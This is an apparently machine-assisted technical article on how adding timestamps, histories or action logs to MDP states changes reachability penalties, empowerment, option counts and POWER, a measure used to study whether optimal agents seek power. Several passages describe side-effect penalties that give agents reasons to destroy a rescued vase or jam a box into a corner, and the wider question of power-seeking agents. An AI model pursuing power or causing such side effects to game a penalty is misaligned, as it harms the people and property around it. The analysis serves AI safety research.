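# How timestamps and histories in the state distort reachability-based measures of power

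## Reachability and the measures of power built on it

Reachability-based measures of power are formal scores of how much an agent can do, based on the situations it can get to. The agent may be a robot, a program, an animal or a person. A model lists the situations, called states, and the measure depends on whether the agent can reach them, how many it can reach, or how much they would be worth to it. Researchers use such scores to train agents that avoid needless damage, to build machines that help people whose goals are unknown, and to study whether capable agents would tend to seek power. Some of these scores change when the number of elapsed steps is added to every state, even though the agent has the same actions and they have the same effects in the modelled world. They change because a time that has passed never returns, so the agent can never return to a state that includes the time.

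### The model and the two-room world

The usual setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, the probabilities of the possible next states. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy assigns an action, or a probability distribution over actions, to each state. A reward function represents a goal by assigning a number to each state or, in some versions, to each pair of state and action. Most measures also use a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that anything that happens t steps from now counts only γ^t as much as it would now. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives in two steps is worth 0.81.

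In a deterministic environment, a move from one state to another is reversible if some policy brings the agent back, and irreversible otherwise. Irreversible moves are not always bad. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) contrasts two irreversible actions, breaking a vase while crossing a room, which the agent could have avoided, and breaking eggs to make an omelette, which it could not.

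A toy world with three states is enough to work through the definitions by hand. The states are room 1, room 2 and "off", and the agent's three actions are "go to room 1", "go to room 2" and "switch off". From either room, each action takes the agent to the state it names in one step with certainty, so an agent in room 1 that chooses "go to room 1" stays there. Off is absorbing, which means all three actions leave the agent there.

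### Reachability

Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of a state y from a state x as

R(x; y) = max over policies of E[γ^N],

where N is the number of steps the policy takes to get from x to y, and E is the average over whatever chance there is in the world. If the agent never arrives, N is infinite and γ^N is zero. A state is always fully reachable from itself, so R(y; y) = 1. The same quantity is the best value an agent could obtain if it received a reward of 1 on arriving at y and nothing otherwise, and one can compute it step by step: for x different from y,

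R(x; y) = γ · max over actions a of Σ p(z | x, a) · R(z; y),

with the sum running over the possible next states z. At γ = 1 the delay stops mattering, and reachability becomes the highest probability, over policies, of ever arriving.

For the two-room world the values are:

| From | to room 1 | to room 2 | to off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room 1 | 1 | γ | γ |
| Room 2 | γ | 1 | γ |
| Off | 0 | 0 | 1 |

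An agent that moves from room 1 to room 2 can return in one step, so R(room 2; room 1) = γ, which is 1 without discounting, and the move is reversible. An agent that switches off can never return, so R(off; room 1) = 0 at every discount factor and switching off is irreversible.

The entries in this table depend on what the modeller counts as returning to the same state. On the podcast AXRP, host Daniel Filan pointed out to Victoria Krakovna that no agent could return to a state if that meant putting all the air molecules back where they were. She replied that states should be described as coarsely as possible while still separating outcomes that people value differently. That is a sensible rule of thumb, but the formula for R doesn't enforce it and works on whatever states the modeller supplies.

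### Penalties and their baselines

One use of reachability is to discourage an agent from doing avoidable damage while it performs a task. At each step the agent receives its task reward minus a penalty, β · d(s; s′), where s is the state it is now in, s′ is a baseline state chosen for comparison, d is some measure of how far the two differ, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The unreachability penalty takes

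d(s; s′) = 1 − R(s; s′),

that is, one minus the reachability of the baseline from the current state. It is for keeping open the way back. In the two-room world, with room 1 as the baseline and no discounting, it comes to 0 in either room and 1 in off.

Krakovna and colleagues compare three baselines. The starting-state baseline is the state in which the agent began. The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in by now if the agent had done nothing since the beginning. The stepwise inaction baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. Suppose that "doing nothing" in the two-room world means staying put, and the agent goes from room 1 to room 2 and then switches off. At the end, the starting-state and inaction baselines are both room 1, while the stepwise baseline is room 2.

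The choice of baseline matters more when the environment changes on its own. In one of the paper's test environments, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person while the agent has an unrelated task. A penalty that compares the present with the starting state, when the sushi was still uneaten, can give the agent a reason to push the dish off the belt. The inaction baseline removes that reason, because the person would have eaten the sushi if the agent had done nothing. But under the same baseline, an agent that earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt may afterwards put the vase back and let it break, because it would have broken if the agent had done nothing. The stepwise baseline prevents this because, once the vase is safe, the penalty uses a state with a safe vase for comparison.

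One drawback of this baseline is that some effects arrive late (a vase placed on the belt breaks only when it reaches the end), so the penalty has to compare how the two states would develop under further inaction, as well as the states themselves. Krakovna described a more basic problem on AXRP. An agent that opens the front door to go shopping makes the open door its new baseline, and is then penalized for closing it. She had come to prefer something closer to the plain inaction baseline, though she said none of the current options was satisfying.

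In the sushi environment with the starting-state baseline, more elaborate penalties made the agent snatch the sushi, as expected, but the plain unreachability penalty did not. The agent could never restore the starting arrangement of belt, dish and agent, so the penalty stayed at its maximum of 1 and had no influence on behaviour. On AXRP, Krakovna attributed this to an artefact of the gridworld (a small world of square cells). The belt's irreversible movement had much the same effect as a clock.

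Even where the baseline is sometimes within reach, the unreachability penalty is crude. Every step that cuts off the baseline for good costs the full 1, whether the agent has broken one vase or a hundred. Relative reachability is for telling such cases apart. It averages the loss of reachability over all states in the model:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0),

where |S| is the number of states and the sum runs over every state x. The "max" means that gains in reachability do not offset losses.

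Krakovna and colleagues consider an example with two vases and four states: both intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. With both intact as the baseline and no discounting, breaking one vase makes two of the four states unreachable (both intact, and only the other vase broken), so the penalty is 2/4. Breaking the remaining vase as well makes three states unreachable and raises the penalty to 3/4. The unreachability penalty would be 1 in both cases. With discounting, the penalty for one broken vase becomes (1 + γ)/4, which approaches 1/2 as γ approaches 1. In the two-room world, with room 1 as the baseline and no discounting, the same calculation gives 0 for room 2 and 2/3 for off.

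The difference affected behaviour in a gridworld where the agent must push a box out of its way. Every push makes the starting state unreachable, but only the shorter route jams the box into a corner. Agents with the unreachability penalty took that route under all three baselines, while agents with relative reachability took the longer one.

Attainable utility is a closely related measure that replaces the reachability of states with the value the agent could obtain under each of a set of reward functions. It averages the absolute change in that value between s′ and s. Relative reachability is nearly a special case, with one reward function per state that gives a reward of 1 for reaching that state, but attainable utility also penalises gains by default.

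### Option counts and empowerment

A simpler measure is the option count of a state, which is the number of distinct states the agent can reach from it. It is meant to summarise how much choice the agent has without assuming what the agent wants. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) uses a count of this kind, called discrete choice, to train a helper. The helper does not know the other agent's goal, so it tries to increase the number of states that agent can reach, for instance by holding down a switch that keeps a door open.

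There are two ways to count, and the paper contains both. Its prose refers to states the agent can reach *within* n steps, while its formula counts the states the agent may occupy *after exactly* n steps:

C(s, n) = number of states x with P(Sₙ = x | S₀ = s) > 0,

where Sₙ is the state after n steps. Franzmeyer and colleagues compute the probability under the policy the other agent actually follows; if that policy gives every action some chance, the count covers everything the agent could do. The cumulative version counts every state that can occur at any step up to n. The two often agree, but not always. An agent that must shuttle between two cells, with no option of waiting, can be in only one cell after exactly n steps, yet it visits both within two.

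In the two-room world the agent can always stay where it is, so the versions coincide. From either room it can reach 3 states, and from off it can reach only off. These counts are the same for any horizon of at least one step.

Empowerment is the information-theoretic version of the same idea. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), wanted a general-purpose utility function that nobody would have to redesign for each animal, robot or task. They imagined an agent that is free to choose any sequence of n actions, and took the agent's influence to be the amount of information about that sequence that could show up in its sensors at the end. In the notation used here,

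Emp(s, n) = max over p(a) of I(A; Sₙ | S₀ = s),

where A is the sequence of n actions, p(a) is a probability distribution over such sequences, and I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. The maximum makes this a channel capacity, the quantity engineers use for the most that a noisy line can carry. Here the agent's actions are the message and the later state is what arrives.

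The maximum also makes empowerment a measure of potential. The distribution p(a) is used to score the state, not to predict what the agent will do. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) separates "potential" empowerment, the original quantity, from "effective" empowerment, the information that a particular set of policies conveys. A hiker on a summit with many trails leading down has high potential empowerment even while sitting still.

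If each action sequence has exactly one outcome, the formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of reachable final states. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) derive this in a survey also titled *Empowerment*. Mutual information equals H(S) − H(S | A), where H is entropy, the average uncertainty in bits. Knowing the action sequence removes all uncertainty about the final state, so H(S | A) is zero. H(S) is largest when the agent chooses its actions so that every reachable final state is equally likely, and it then equals the logarithm of the number of those states.

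So an agent in either of the two rooms has an empowerment of log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits. Looking further ahead doesn't increase it. Over two steps there are nine action sequences, of which two end in room 1, two in room 2 and five in off. There are still only three outcomes, and the agent can give each a probability of one third by choosing uniformly among three sequences, one for each outcome. From off, every sequence has the same result, so empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. Salge and colleagues treat zero empowerment as equivalent to the agent's death.

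In the original definition, the channel ends at a sensor, which need not register the whole state. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, a companion paper from 2005 by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, shows how much the choice of sensor can affect empowerment. On an endless empty grid, an agent that can step in four directions or wait can reach 61 cells in five steps, so its empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere. When the grid also contains a box that the agent can push, empowerment stays at 5.93 bits everywhere if the agent senses only its own position. If it also senses the box's position, empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because paths that end in the same cell can leave the box in different places. The agent moves in the same way in both cases, so the increase comes entirely from counting the box's position as part of the outcome. The box is at least a real object that the agent controls,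 and it is less clear how to interpret such an increase when the extra item is a record of the agent's own past.

The definition allows such records. Klyubin and colleagues noted that a sequence of sensor readings, or the agent's memory, could replace the final reading. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), the sensor is an explicit matrix that selects the components of the state the agent seeks to control. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) instead measures the information that actions carry about the entire trajectory, with an agent that can react to what it sees along the way.

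Empowerment and counts of reachable states can miss losses that relative reachability detects. Krakovna and colleagues observe that an agent's empowerment can stay the same if it loses access to one state and gains access to another, so an agent could destroy a vase, open up some unrelated possibility, and show no loss. Relative reachability compares states one by one, so it would register the loss of the vase.

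### POWER

The remaining measure attaches value to what the agent can reach. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, set out to capture the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They draw reward functions at random from some distribution and consider, for each one, the optimal value V*(s), the largest expected sum of discounted rewards an agent could collect from s onwards. Averaging over the reward functions, with one adjustment and one rescaling, gives

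POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)],

where R(s), with a single argument, is the reward for being in s and not a reachability. Subtracting it removes the one reward over which the agent has no control, since it is already there. The factor in front keeps the result on the scale of a single step's reward; without it, the sums tend to grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) connects power to reachability through visit distributions. A policy's visit distribution lists the discounted number of visits the agent will make to each state. The policy's value is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the state's reward, and the optimal value is the highest sum available. An agent with more visit distributions to choose from can do at least as well for any goal. The paper therefore defines a state as affording more options if the agent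 can produce a larger set of visit distributions from there, allowing for a relabelling of states.

The lists are easy to write out for the two-room world if we consider only policies that always do the same thing in the same state. An agent in room 1 can stay for good, switch off at once, or move to room 2 and then stay there, return and keep alternating, or switch off. That makes five visit distributions from room 1, and there is only one from off. Whatever the reward function, though, it is optimal for an agent in either room to go straight to the state with the highest reward and stay there, so the rooms have the highest POWER that any state can have under a given reward distribution.

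POWER measures how well an agent could do, on average, from a given state. Turner and colleagues connect it with behaviour through a second quantity, the optimality probability of an action, which is the probability that a reward function drawn from the chosen distribution makes that action optimal. Both quantities depend on that distribution. For example, if it puts all its weight on a goal satisfied only by being off, the off state has the highest POWER.

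## How a clock or a record turns the state graph into one without return

A modeller can attach extra information to each state of an MDP without changing the world the states describe. Call the original states base states, and a base state with information attached an augmented state. If the attached information is the elapsed time, or a full record of what has happened, the agent can never be in the same augmented state twice.

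### Three ways to augment a state

Suppose that in the base model an action a leads from state s to state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). The simplest addition is a timestamp, the number of steps elapsed. An augmented state is then a pair (s, t), the clock starts at t = 0, and every action moves it on by one:

(s, t) → (s′, t + 1) with probability p(s′ | s, a).

A state history is the sequence of base states the agent has visited, ending with the one it is in now. Every action adds an entry:

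(s₀, …, sₜ) → (s₀, …, sₜ, s′) with probability p(s′ | sₜ, a).

An action log is the sequence of actions the agent has chosen. The augmented state consists of the base state s and the log ℓ, which is empty at the start:

(s, ℓ) → (s′, ℓa) with probability p(s′ | s, a),

where ℓa is the old log with a written at the end.

The probabilities on the right all come from the base model. The additions don't change which actions the agent has or where they lead. Suppose an agent in the two-room world starts in room 1, goes to room 2 and comes back. In the base model, it is in its starting state again. In each augmented model, it is in a different state from the one it started in: (room 1, 2) with a timestamp, (room 1, room 2, room 1) with a state history, and room 1 plus the log "go to room 2, go to room 1" with an action log.

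### Why no augmented state can recur

Let L be the timestamp, or the number of entries in the history or log. Every transition raises L by exactly 1, whichever action the agent picks and whatever the random outcome. An agent that leaves an augmented state with L = 5 will be in a state with L = 5 + k after k ≥ 1 steps, so it can never return to the state it left. The graph with an arrow for each possible transition therefore has no loops.

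In such a graph, an agent that waits in room 1 still changes state, from (room 1, 5) to (room 1, 6). Off is no longer strictly absorbing either, because (off, 5) leads to (off, 6). Every step leads to a new state, so an endless run passes through infinitely many states. A finite model therefore has to stop the clock, usually by sending the agent to a terminal state after a fixed number of steps.

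The proof depends on L never going down. A 24-hour clock resets every day, so an agent can return to the same room at the same hour. A record of only the last two base states can also recur, since an agent that waits in room 1 keeps the record "room 1, room 1" at every step. A car's odometer is an intermediate case, because a parked car can stay in the same state indefinitely but can't return to its old reading after it drives off.

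### Layers and trees

Timestamps divide the graph into layers, one for each step, and every arrow runs from one layer to the next. Different paths can still lead to the same state. After two steps, an agent that waited in room 1 and an agent that went to room 2 and came back are both in state (room 1, 2), so they can reach the same states from there.

With state histories, paths that separate never meet again. Each history except the first has exactly one predecessor, the same history without its last entry, so the graph is a tree. Each history has one successor for every base state that could come next. In the two-room world, a history that ends in a room has three successors, and a history that ends in off has one.

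An action log branches once for each action. Suppose the world is deterministic, the starting state is fixed, and the same actions are available everywhere. Then the log determines the base state, and the graph is a tree with the same number of branches at every node. *Probabilistic Language Tries* (2026) uses this kind of rooted tree, with sequences of tokens or actions as nodes, to describe both text generators and game-playing programs. In the two-room world, the log branches three ways even after the agent has switched off, because "go to room 1" and "go to room 2" still make different entries although neither has any effect.

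The number of different states in which the agent can be after a given number of steps from room 1 shows how far the three constructions diverge:

| Steps taken | Base states | With timestamp | With state history | With action log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 15 | 27 |
| 10 | 3 | 3 | 2,047 | 59,049 |

After t steps there are 2^(t+1) − 1 histories and 3^t logs. The gap between the last two columns comes entirely from actions that produce identical transitions, here the three actions in off. A state history records the states that actions lead to but not the actions themselves, so it can't distinguish two actions that lead to the same state. In a deterministic world where different actions always led to different states, the two trees would have the same shape.

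When actions have random outcomes, a log of actions alone may not turn the state graph into a tree. Suppose we add an action "toss a coin" that puts the agent in room 1 or room 2 at random, and the agent follows it with "go to room 1". Whichever way the coin fell, the agent is now in room 1 with the same log, so two paths have met. To get a tree, the modeller has to log the outcomes along with the actions.

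### Why modellers add clocks and records

The modeller often has to include a clock or a record in the state, because an MDP's state must by definition contain everything, apart from the action, that affects transitions or rewards.

Time limits are a common example. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a small task with two states, A and B. In A the agent can stay for no reward or jump to B for a reward of 1. B is a trap with a penalty of 1 at every step. If the task lasts three steps, jumping at the first step yields 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, jumping at the second yields 0, and jumping at the last yields 1. The best plan is therefore to jump at the last step, but an agent that sees only "A" cannot tell which step that is, so it does best to stay in A and earn nothing.

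Pardo and colleagues conclude that the remaining time is part of the state in any task with a real time limit. They describe the resulting model, which is again a layered graph, as "a stack of T time-independent MDPs", with every action taking the agent to the next one down. If the limit is always the same, elapsed time works as well as remaining time. They trained agents with and without this information on 19 simulated control tasks and found that it significantly improved performance and stability. One simulated hopping robot learned to throw itself forwards as its time ran out, to gain a little distance. In other tasks, the limit is only a convenience of training and the agent should learn to carry on indefinitely, so the limit isn't part of the environment. For these, Pardo and colleagues instead recommend that the learning algorithm include an estimate of the value still to come after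 the cut-off.

A modeller also needs a clock if the rules of the world change with time. If a shop locks its door at six, the modeller needs to know both the time and the agent's position to predict what happens when the agent pushes the door.

Rewards that depend on the past require some record of it. Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues (2011), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards*, give the example of a care robot that should earn a reward for making sure a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours. Whether the patient should take a pill now depends on when they took the last one. The traditional remedy is to add enough history to the state to determine the reward, which can be much less than the full history. If only the first achievement of a goal earns a reward, one extra bit recording whether the agent has achieved the goal before is enough.

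In their smallest example, two base states become four expanded ones. The agent passes through the rewarded expanded state exactly once and can't return to the one before it, but then moves freely between the other two. A one-bit record therefore rules out some returns, while a full history rules out all of them. *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* (2017) generalises the idea by attaching finite automata, simple machines with a fixed number of internal states, to track the part of the history relevant to each reward.

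An agent that can't see the whole state may need its history to work out where it is. If two corridors look alike, for example, it can tell them apart only by the turns it has taken. Majeed and Hutter (2018), in *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes*, start from the most general version of this problem, in which the agent knows only its past actions, observations and rewards. Every interaction produces a history that has never occurred before, so they conclude that each history must be treated as a separate state. They regard the resulting infinite number of states as a serious drawback, and most of their paper is about when histories can safely be merged.

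Side-effect penalties can need a clock too, because they compare the current state with a counterfactual one. Armstrong (2020), in *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, points out that the starting-state and inaction baselines don't depend on anything the agent has done. But the inaction baseline changes with time. In the sushi environment, for example, the dish is still full after one step of inaction and empty some steps later. The same arrangement of agent and dish can therefore incur different penalties at different times, so the penalty is a function of the state only if the state includes the time. With the stepwise baseline, as Armstrong notes, the penalty depends on the previous state as well as the current one. A modeller may add a clock in order to define a penalty for irreversible changes, but once the state includes the time, the agent can never return to an earlier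 state.

An action log is now the standard state for language models trained by reinforcement learning, where each token (a word or part of a word) counts as an action. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, define the state as the prompt together with all the tokens generated so far, and each transition adds the new token at the end. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (2025) uses the same states and groups them by step. No partial text can recur, since the text only gets longer. The only state in Han and Hu's model that can repeat is the absorbing state after the end-of-sequence token, when generation has stopped. The logged text is also the model's output, and the reward depends on all of it.

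### Records that nobody intended

A state can also contain a record that the modeller never meant to add. Someone may write down the agent's every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the state includes the blog's contents, it contains an action log, and researchers have argued over whether such a log could abolish the incentive to seek power. Security camera footage also serves as an action log if it shows the agent's actions. Even footage of an empty room gets longer with every frame, so its length works as a timestamp.

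The state can record time without containing an explicit clock or log. It does so if somebody who knew the full state, the starting state and the laws of the world could work out how much time had passed. If this is always possible, no state can occur twice, because a state that occurred at two different times would leave the elapsed time ambiguous. A steadily burning candle records time in this way until it goes out, as does the belt in the sushi environment while the dish is still moving along it.

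Very detailed physical models can pass it as well. In a deterministic, time-reversible world, the laws of physics allow earlier states to be calculated from the present one. If the state includes the position and motion of every particle, everything the agent has done may have left some trace, such as a scuff on the floor or slightly warmer air, and the present state may then fix the entire past. Daniel Filan's example of the air molecules uses such a state.

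Reversible laws alone don't guarantee that the present state fixes the past if the agent's choices enter the model from outside. On a ring of cells where the agent steps left or right, it can undo every step, but its being in cell 3 doesn't determine whether it came from cell 2 or cell 4. It can also return to cell 3 as often as it likes. The present fixes the past only if traces of earlier choices persist in the state. That is plausible for a model that includes every particle, but false for most toy worlds. It also can't hold forever in a model with finitely many states, because an endless run would run out of new ones.

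Even when the present state determines the sequence of past states, it determines the past actions only where different actions had different effects. If two actions would have produced the same transition, no later state shows which one the agent chose. An implicit record of this kind therefore produces a tree of state histories, in which ineffective actions add no branches. For such actions to add branches, the model must include an explicit log or some physical trace of the choice itself.

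### Optimal values and choices stay the same

Augmentation has such a large effect on the graph that one might expect it to affect what a sensible agent does. It has no such effect if the agent's goal concerns only the base state. Given a reward function R on base states, define the lifted reward function on augmented states by

R̂(s, m) = R(s),

where m is the timestamp, history or log. The lifted function looks at the base state and ignores m. The claim is that the optimal value of an augmented state under R̂ equals the optimal value of its base state under R, and that the same actions are optimal in both.

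The proof goes by induction on the number of steps still to come. Let Vₙ(s) be the most the agent can expect to collect from s when n steps remain, and V̂ₙ(s, m) the same quantity in the augmented model. With no steps remaining, both are just the current reward, so V̂₀(s, m) = R(s) = V₀(s). Now suppose the two agree for n steps. With n + 1 steps remaining, the augmented model gives

V̂ₙ₊₁(s, m) = R(s) + γ · max over a of Σ p(s′ | s, a) · V̂ₙ(s′, m′),

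where m′ is the updated record. By assumption V̂ₙ(s′, m′) = Vₙ(s′), whatever m′ is. Substituting this makes the right-hand side the formula for Vₙ₊₁(s), so the two agree for n + 1 steps as well, and hence for any number. With bounded rewards and γ below 1, both quantities settle down to the infinite-horizon optimal values as n grows, which must therefore be equal too. Each action also has the same expected result in both models, so the best actions coincide.

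As a check, suppose room 2 gives a reward of 1 per step, the other states give 0, and γ = 0.9. Staying in room 2 forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Room 1 is one step away, so it is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Room 1 is also worth 9 at step 7 or after any log of actions, and the best action in every case is to go to room 2.

Panangaden, Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions*, give a more general result about MDP homomorphisms, which are maps from a detailed model onto a simpler one. The rewards must match, and the probability of moving from one simple state to another must equal the total probability of moving from a detailed state that the first stands for to any of those that the second stands for. Such a map preserves optimal values, and an optimal policy for the simple model remains optimal in the detailed one.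 Erasing a timestamp or record is a map of this kind. Panangaden and colleagues credit the result for finitely many states to Ravindran and Barto and extend it to continuous spaces with a similar induction. Majeed and Hutter prove a counterpart for histories.

The equality holds for optimal values and for policies that ignore the record, but not for every policy an agent could follow. "Stay in room 2 until step 10, then switch off" is a valid policy on timestamped states, and it makes room 2 worth more at step 1 than at step 9. No policy that depends only on the base state matches it. But an agent with a lifted reward function gains nothing from such policies except new ways to break ties. The standard account of an MDP already allows them. In University of Washington's *MDP Model of Agency*, the agent knows its entire history and may use all of it.

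Adding an idle clock or log changes neither the dynamics nor the best course of action for any goal about base states. So if a measure of power changes when a modeller adds one, the change comes from what the measure counts or averages over. A count of reachable states changes if it treats room 1 at step 5 and room 1 at step 6 as different states. Reachability changes because "room 1 at step 5" is a different target from "room 1 at any time", and only the second corresponds to a lifted reward.

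An average over goals changes because the augmented model allows many more goals. A reward function for the two-room world consists of three numbers. Over ten steps from room 1, there are 31 timestamped states, or 88,573 states with an action log, and each can have its own reward. A lifted function is still determined by only three numbers. If one draws the reward of each augmented state independently from a continuous distribution, such as the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, the probability of drawing a lifted function is zero.

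## Penalties for losing the way back

If states include the time, the unreachability penalty depends on whether the baseline lies in the past, present or future. An agent can never reach a baseline with an earlier timestamp than its own, and it can reach one with the same timestamp only if it is already there. It may be able to reach a baseline with a later timestamp, but the commonly used baselines do not lie in the future.

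### The starting state as the baseline

If an agent in the two-room world starts in (room 1, 0), one step later it is in (room 1, 1), (room 2, 1) or (off, 1), and none of these leads back to (room 1, 0). The reachability of the baseline is therefore 0 and the penalty is 1, at every discount factor and for the rest of the episode. Without the timestamp, only switching off would lead to a penalty of 1. State histories and action logs have the same effect as a timestamp.

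If the task lasts a fixed number of steps, a constant penalty doesn't change what the agent does, because it loses the same total whichever actions it picks. If the agent can finish early, a constant penalty is a reason to hurry. In the gridworld where the agent has to push a box out of its way, Krakovna and colleagues give it 50 points for reaching the goal and take away 1 for each move. The short route, which jams the box into a corner, earns 45 points, and the safe route earns 43 because it is two moves longer. With a clock in the state and the starting state as the baseline, the penalty meant to protect the box takes away a further β for each move. This increases the short route's advantage from 2 points to 2 + 2β, which gives the agent more reason to jam the box.

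In the sushi environment, the moving belt kept the unreachability penalty at 1, an early example of a constant penalty. The agent behaved as if there were no penalty, which was the desired behaviour here because an agent without a penalty has no reason to touch the sushi. Krakovna and colleagues trained their agents with tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated values for each action in each state, and averaged a scaled performance score over 20 random seeds.

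The state here did not include a clock, but adding one would have the same effect in every environment, including those where the penalty is useful. The result also seems to depend on details of the set-up. In an earlier round of experiments, the agent with a penalty for losing reversibility did take the dish off the belt, according to a summary for a general audience by Krakovna (2018) in *AI Safety*.

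### Baselines that move with the clock

The inaction baseline has the same timestamp as the current state. If doing nothing means staying in room 1, the baseline at step t is (room 1, t). An agent in (room 1, t) is already at the baseline, so its penalty is 0. An agent in (room 2, t) can go to room 1, but it arrives at step t + 1, so it can never reach (room 1, t) and its penalty is the full 1. An agent in (off, t) also has a penalty of 1. Changing rooms is therefore penalized as much as switching off. The discount factor no longer affects the penalty, because the number of steps to the baseline is either zero or infinite.

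The table shows the undiscounted penalty, with this baseline, for an agent that goes to room 2, comes back and then switches off.

| Latest action | No augmentation | With timestamp | With state history or action log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to room 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Go to room 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Switch off | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a timestamp, the agent can remove the penalty by returning to where it would have been under the default. A history or log permanently records any departure, so after a single one the penalty stays at 1.

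A timestamp reduces the penalty to a crude measure of distance, which is 0 if two states are the same and 1 if they differ. This measure is symmetric, since the distance from x to y equals the distance from y to x. Krakovna and colleagues argue against symmetric measures because they penalize preventing an irreversible event as much as causing one. In their example, an agent rescues a vase from a conveyor belt. Without a timestamp or discounting, the unreachability penalty after the rescue is 0, since the agent could still put the vase back on the belt and reach the baseline. With a timestamp, the agent receives a penalty of 1 at every step until the world looks exactly as it would have under inaction, with the vase broken, so it has a reason to collect its reward for the rescue and then destroy the vase.

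Even without a timestamp, discounting can create the same incentive, as Krakovna and colleagues note for relative reachability. An intact vase takes a few steps to break, so the agent receives a small penalty for that delay at each step, and these penalties can add up over a long episode. A timestamp raises each of these penalties to the maximum.

Under the stepwise baseline, an agent incurs a penalty of 1 when it moves to room 2 or switches off, and no further penalty for staying there or staying off. With an action log, it can incur the penalty even when its action has no effect. Suppose the default action in the off state is "switch off". An agent that chooses "go to room 1" remains off, but its log differs from the default log, so it incurs a penalty of 1. Every action other than the default now incurs this same penalty.

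A baseline in the future behaves better until the clock reaches it. In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, posted on the forum LessWrong under the name Vika (2020), Krakovna suggested picking a single baseline at random from the states that would occur under inaction, so that the baseline doesn't depend on elapsed time. Suppose the state still includes a clock and the baseline is (room 1, 6). At any earlier step t, an agent in either room can still be in room 1 at step 6, so the reachability is γ^(6 − t), and from off it is 0. The penalty therefore distinguishes reversible from irreversible moves until step 6. At step 6 it depends only on whether the agent is in room 1, and from step 7 onwards it is always 1.

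### Exploration with a guaranteed return

Before anyone proposed relative reachability, researchers had defined safety as the possibility of return. An agent that learns by trial and error needs to visit unfamiliar states, and some of them may be traps. Standard exploration algorithms assume that the environment is ergodic, meaning the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy. The assumption fails for a helicopter, for example, which can't recover on its own from a crash. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) object in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* that most physical systems would break before an agent had explored them properly.

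Moldovan and Abbeel require the agent's policy to be δ-safe. Suppose someone recalls the agent at a random time T. The policy is δ-safe if some return policy would bring the agent from its state at that time to its home state with probability at least δ, averaged over the agent's uncertainty about the environment. In an ergodic environment, every policy is δ-safe for every δ. Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so they use a stricter condition that is easier to compute and implies δ-safety.

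A timestamp makes every environment non-ergodic, and one can work out exactly what it does to this definition. Moldovan and Abbeel assume that the recall comes at each step with probability 1 − γ, so the probability of a successful return is

Σ (1 − γ) · γ^t · P(return to the home state from the state at step t),

summed over t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. If the home state is (s₀, 0), the agent can return only if the recall comes before its first step. Every term after t = 0 vanishes and the sum is 1 − γ for every policy. In one of their experiments γ was 0.999, so with a clock in the home state every policy would have a safety level of 0.001. For any δ above that, the agent has no permissible policy. For any δ below it, all policies count as safe, including driving into a crater.

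In that experiment, a simulated rover explored a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. It could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could get stuck. Without a safety constraint, it soon got stuck in a crater. With δ = 0.98, it covered more ground and reduced the uncertainty in its map by more than twice as much (7,680 against 3,214 on the entropy measure). The method worked because each state was a 20-metre square of ground. If the state had also included what the rover knew, the rover could not have returned to its home state, because it learned something at almost every step.

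Letting the agent return to any of several states removes the problem only if those states cover later times. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) requires that the agent be able to return to a set of states it has already classified as safe. The paper notes that even a single state can satisfy this requirement if some action leads from that state back to itself, but no state has such an action when states include a timestamp.

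*Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trains two policies, one to perform the task and one to undo it. Before taking an action the task policy proposes, the agent checks the reset policy's estimate of how well it could recover afterwards. If the estimate is too low, the reset policy takes over. A person has to restore the environment only after repeated resets fail. If a successful reset earns 1 and anything else earns 0, the estimate is the probability of success. For a start at (s₀, 0), the true probability is zero after any action, so once the estimates were accurate, the agent would reject every action and never begin its task.

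The experiments avoided this because Eysenbach and colleagues based the reset reward on physical features. A simulated running robot earned it for being near its starting point and standing upright, and a puck-pushing arm earned it for bringing the puck back. The reward didn't depend on the time, so the agent could succeed at any step. On the puck task, the method matched the standard approach's final reward with half as many manual resets, and on the running task it needed about a tenth as many. Eysenbach and colleagues expected a related difficulty with real robots, which would have to infer from noisy sensors whether two states were the same. *Leave no Trace* uses a learned estimate of whether the agent can return. Other researchers have trained models to score how reversible individual transitions are, as in *Learning the Arrow of Time* (2019).

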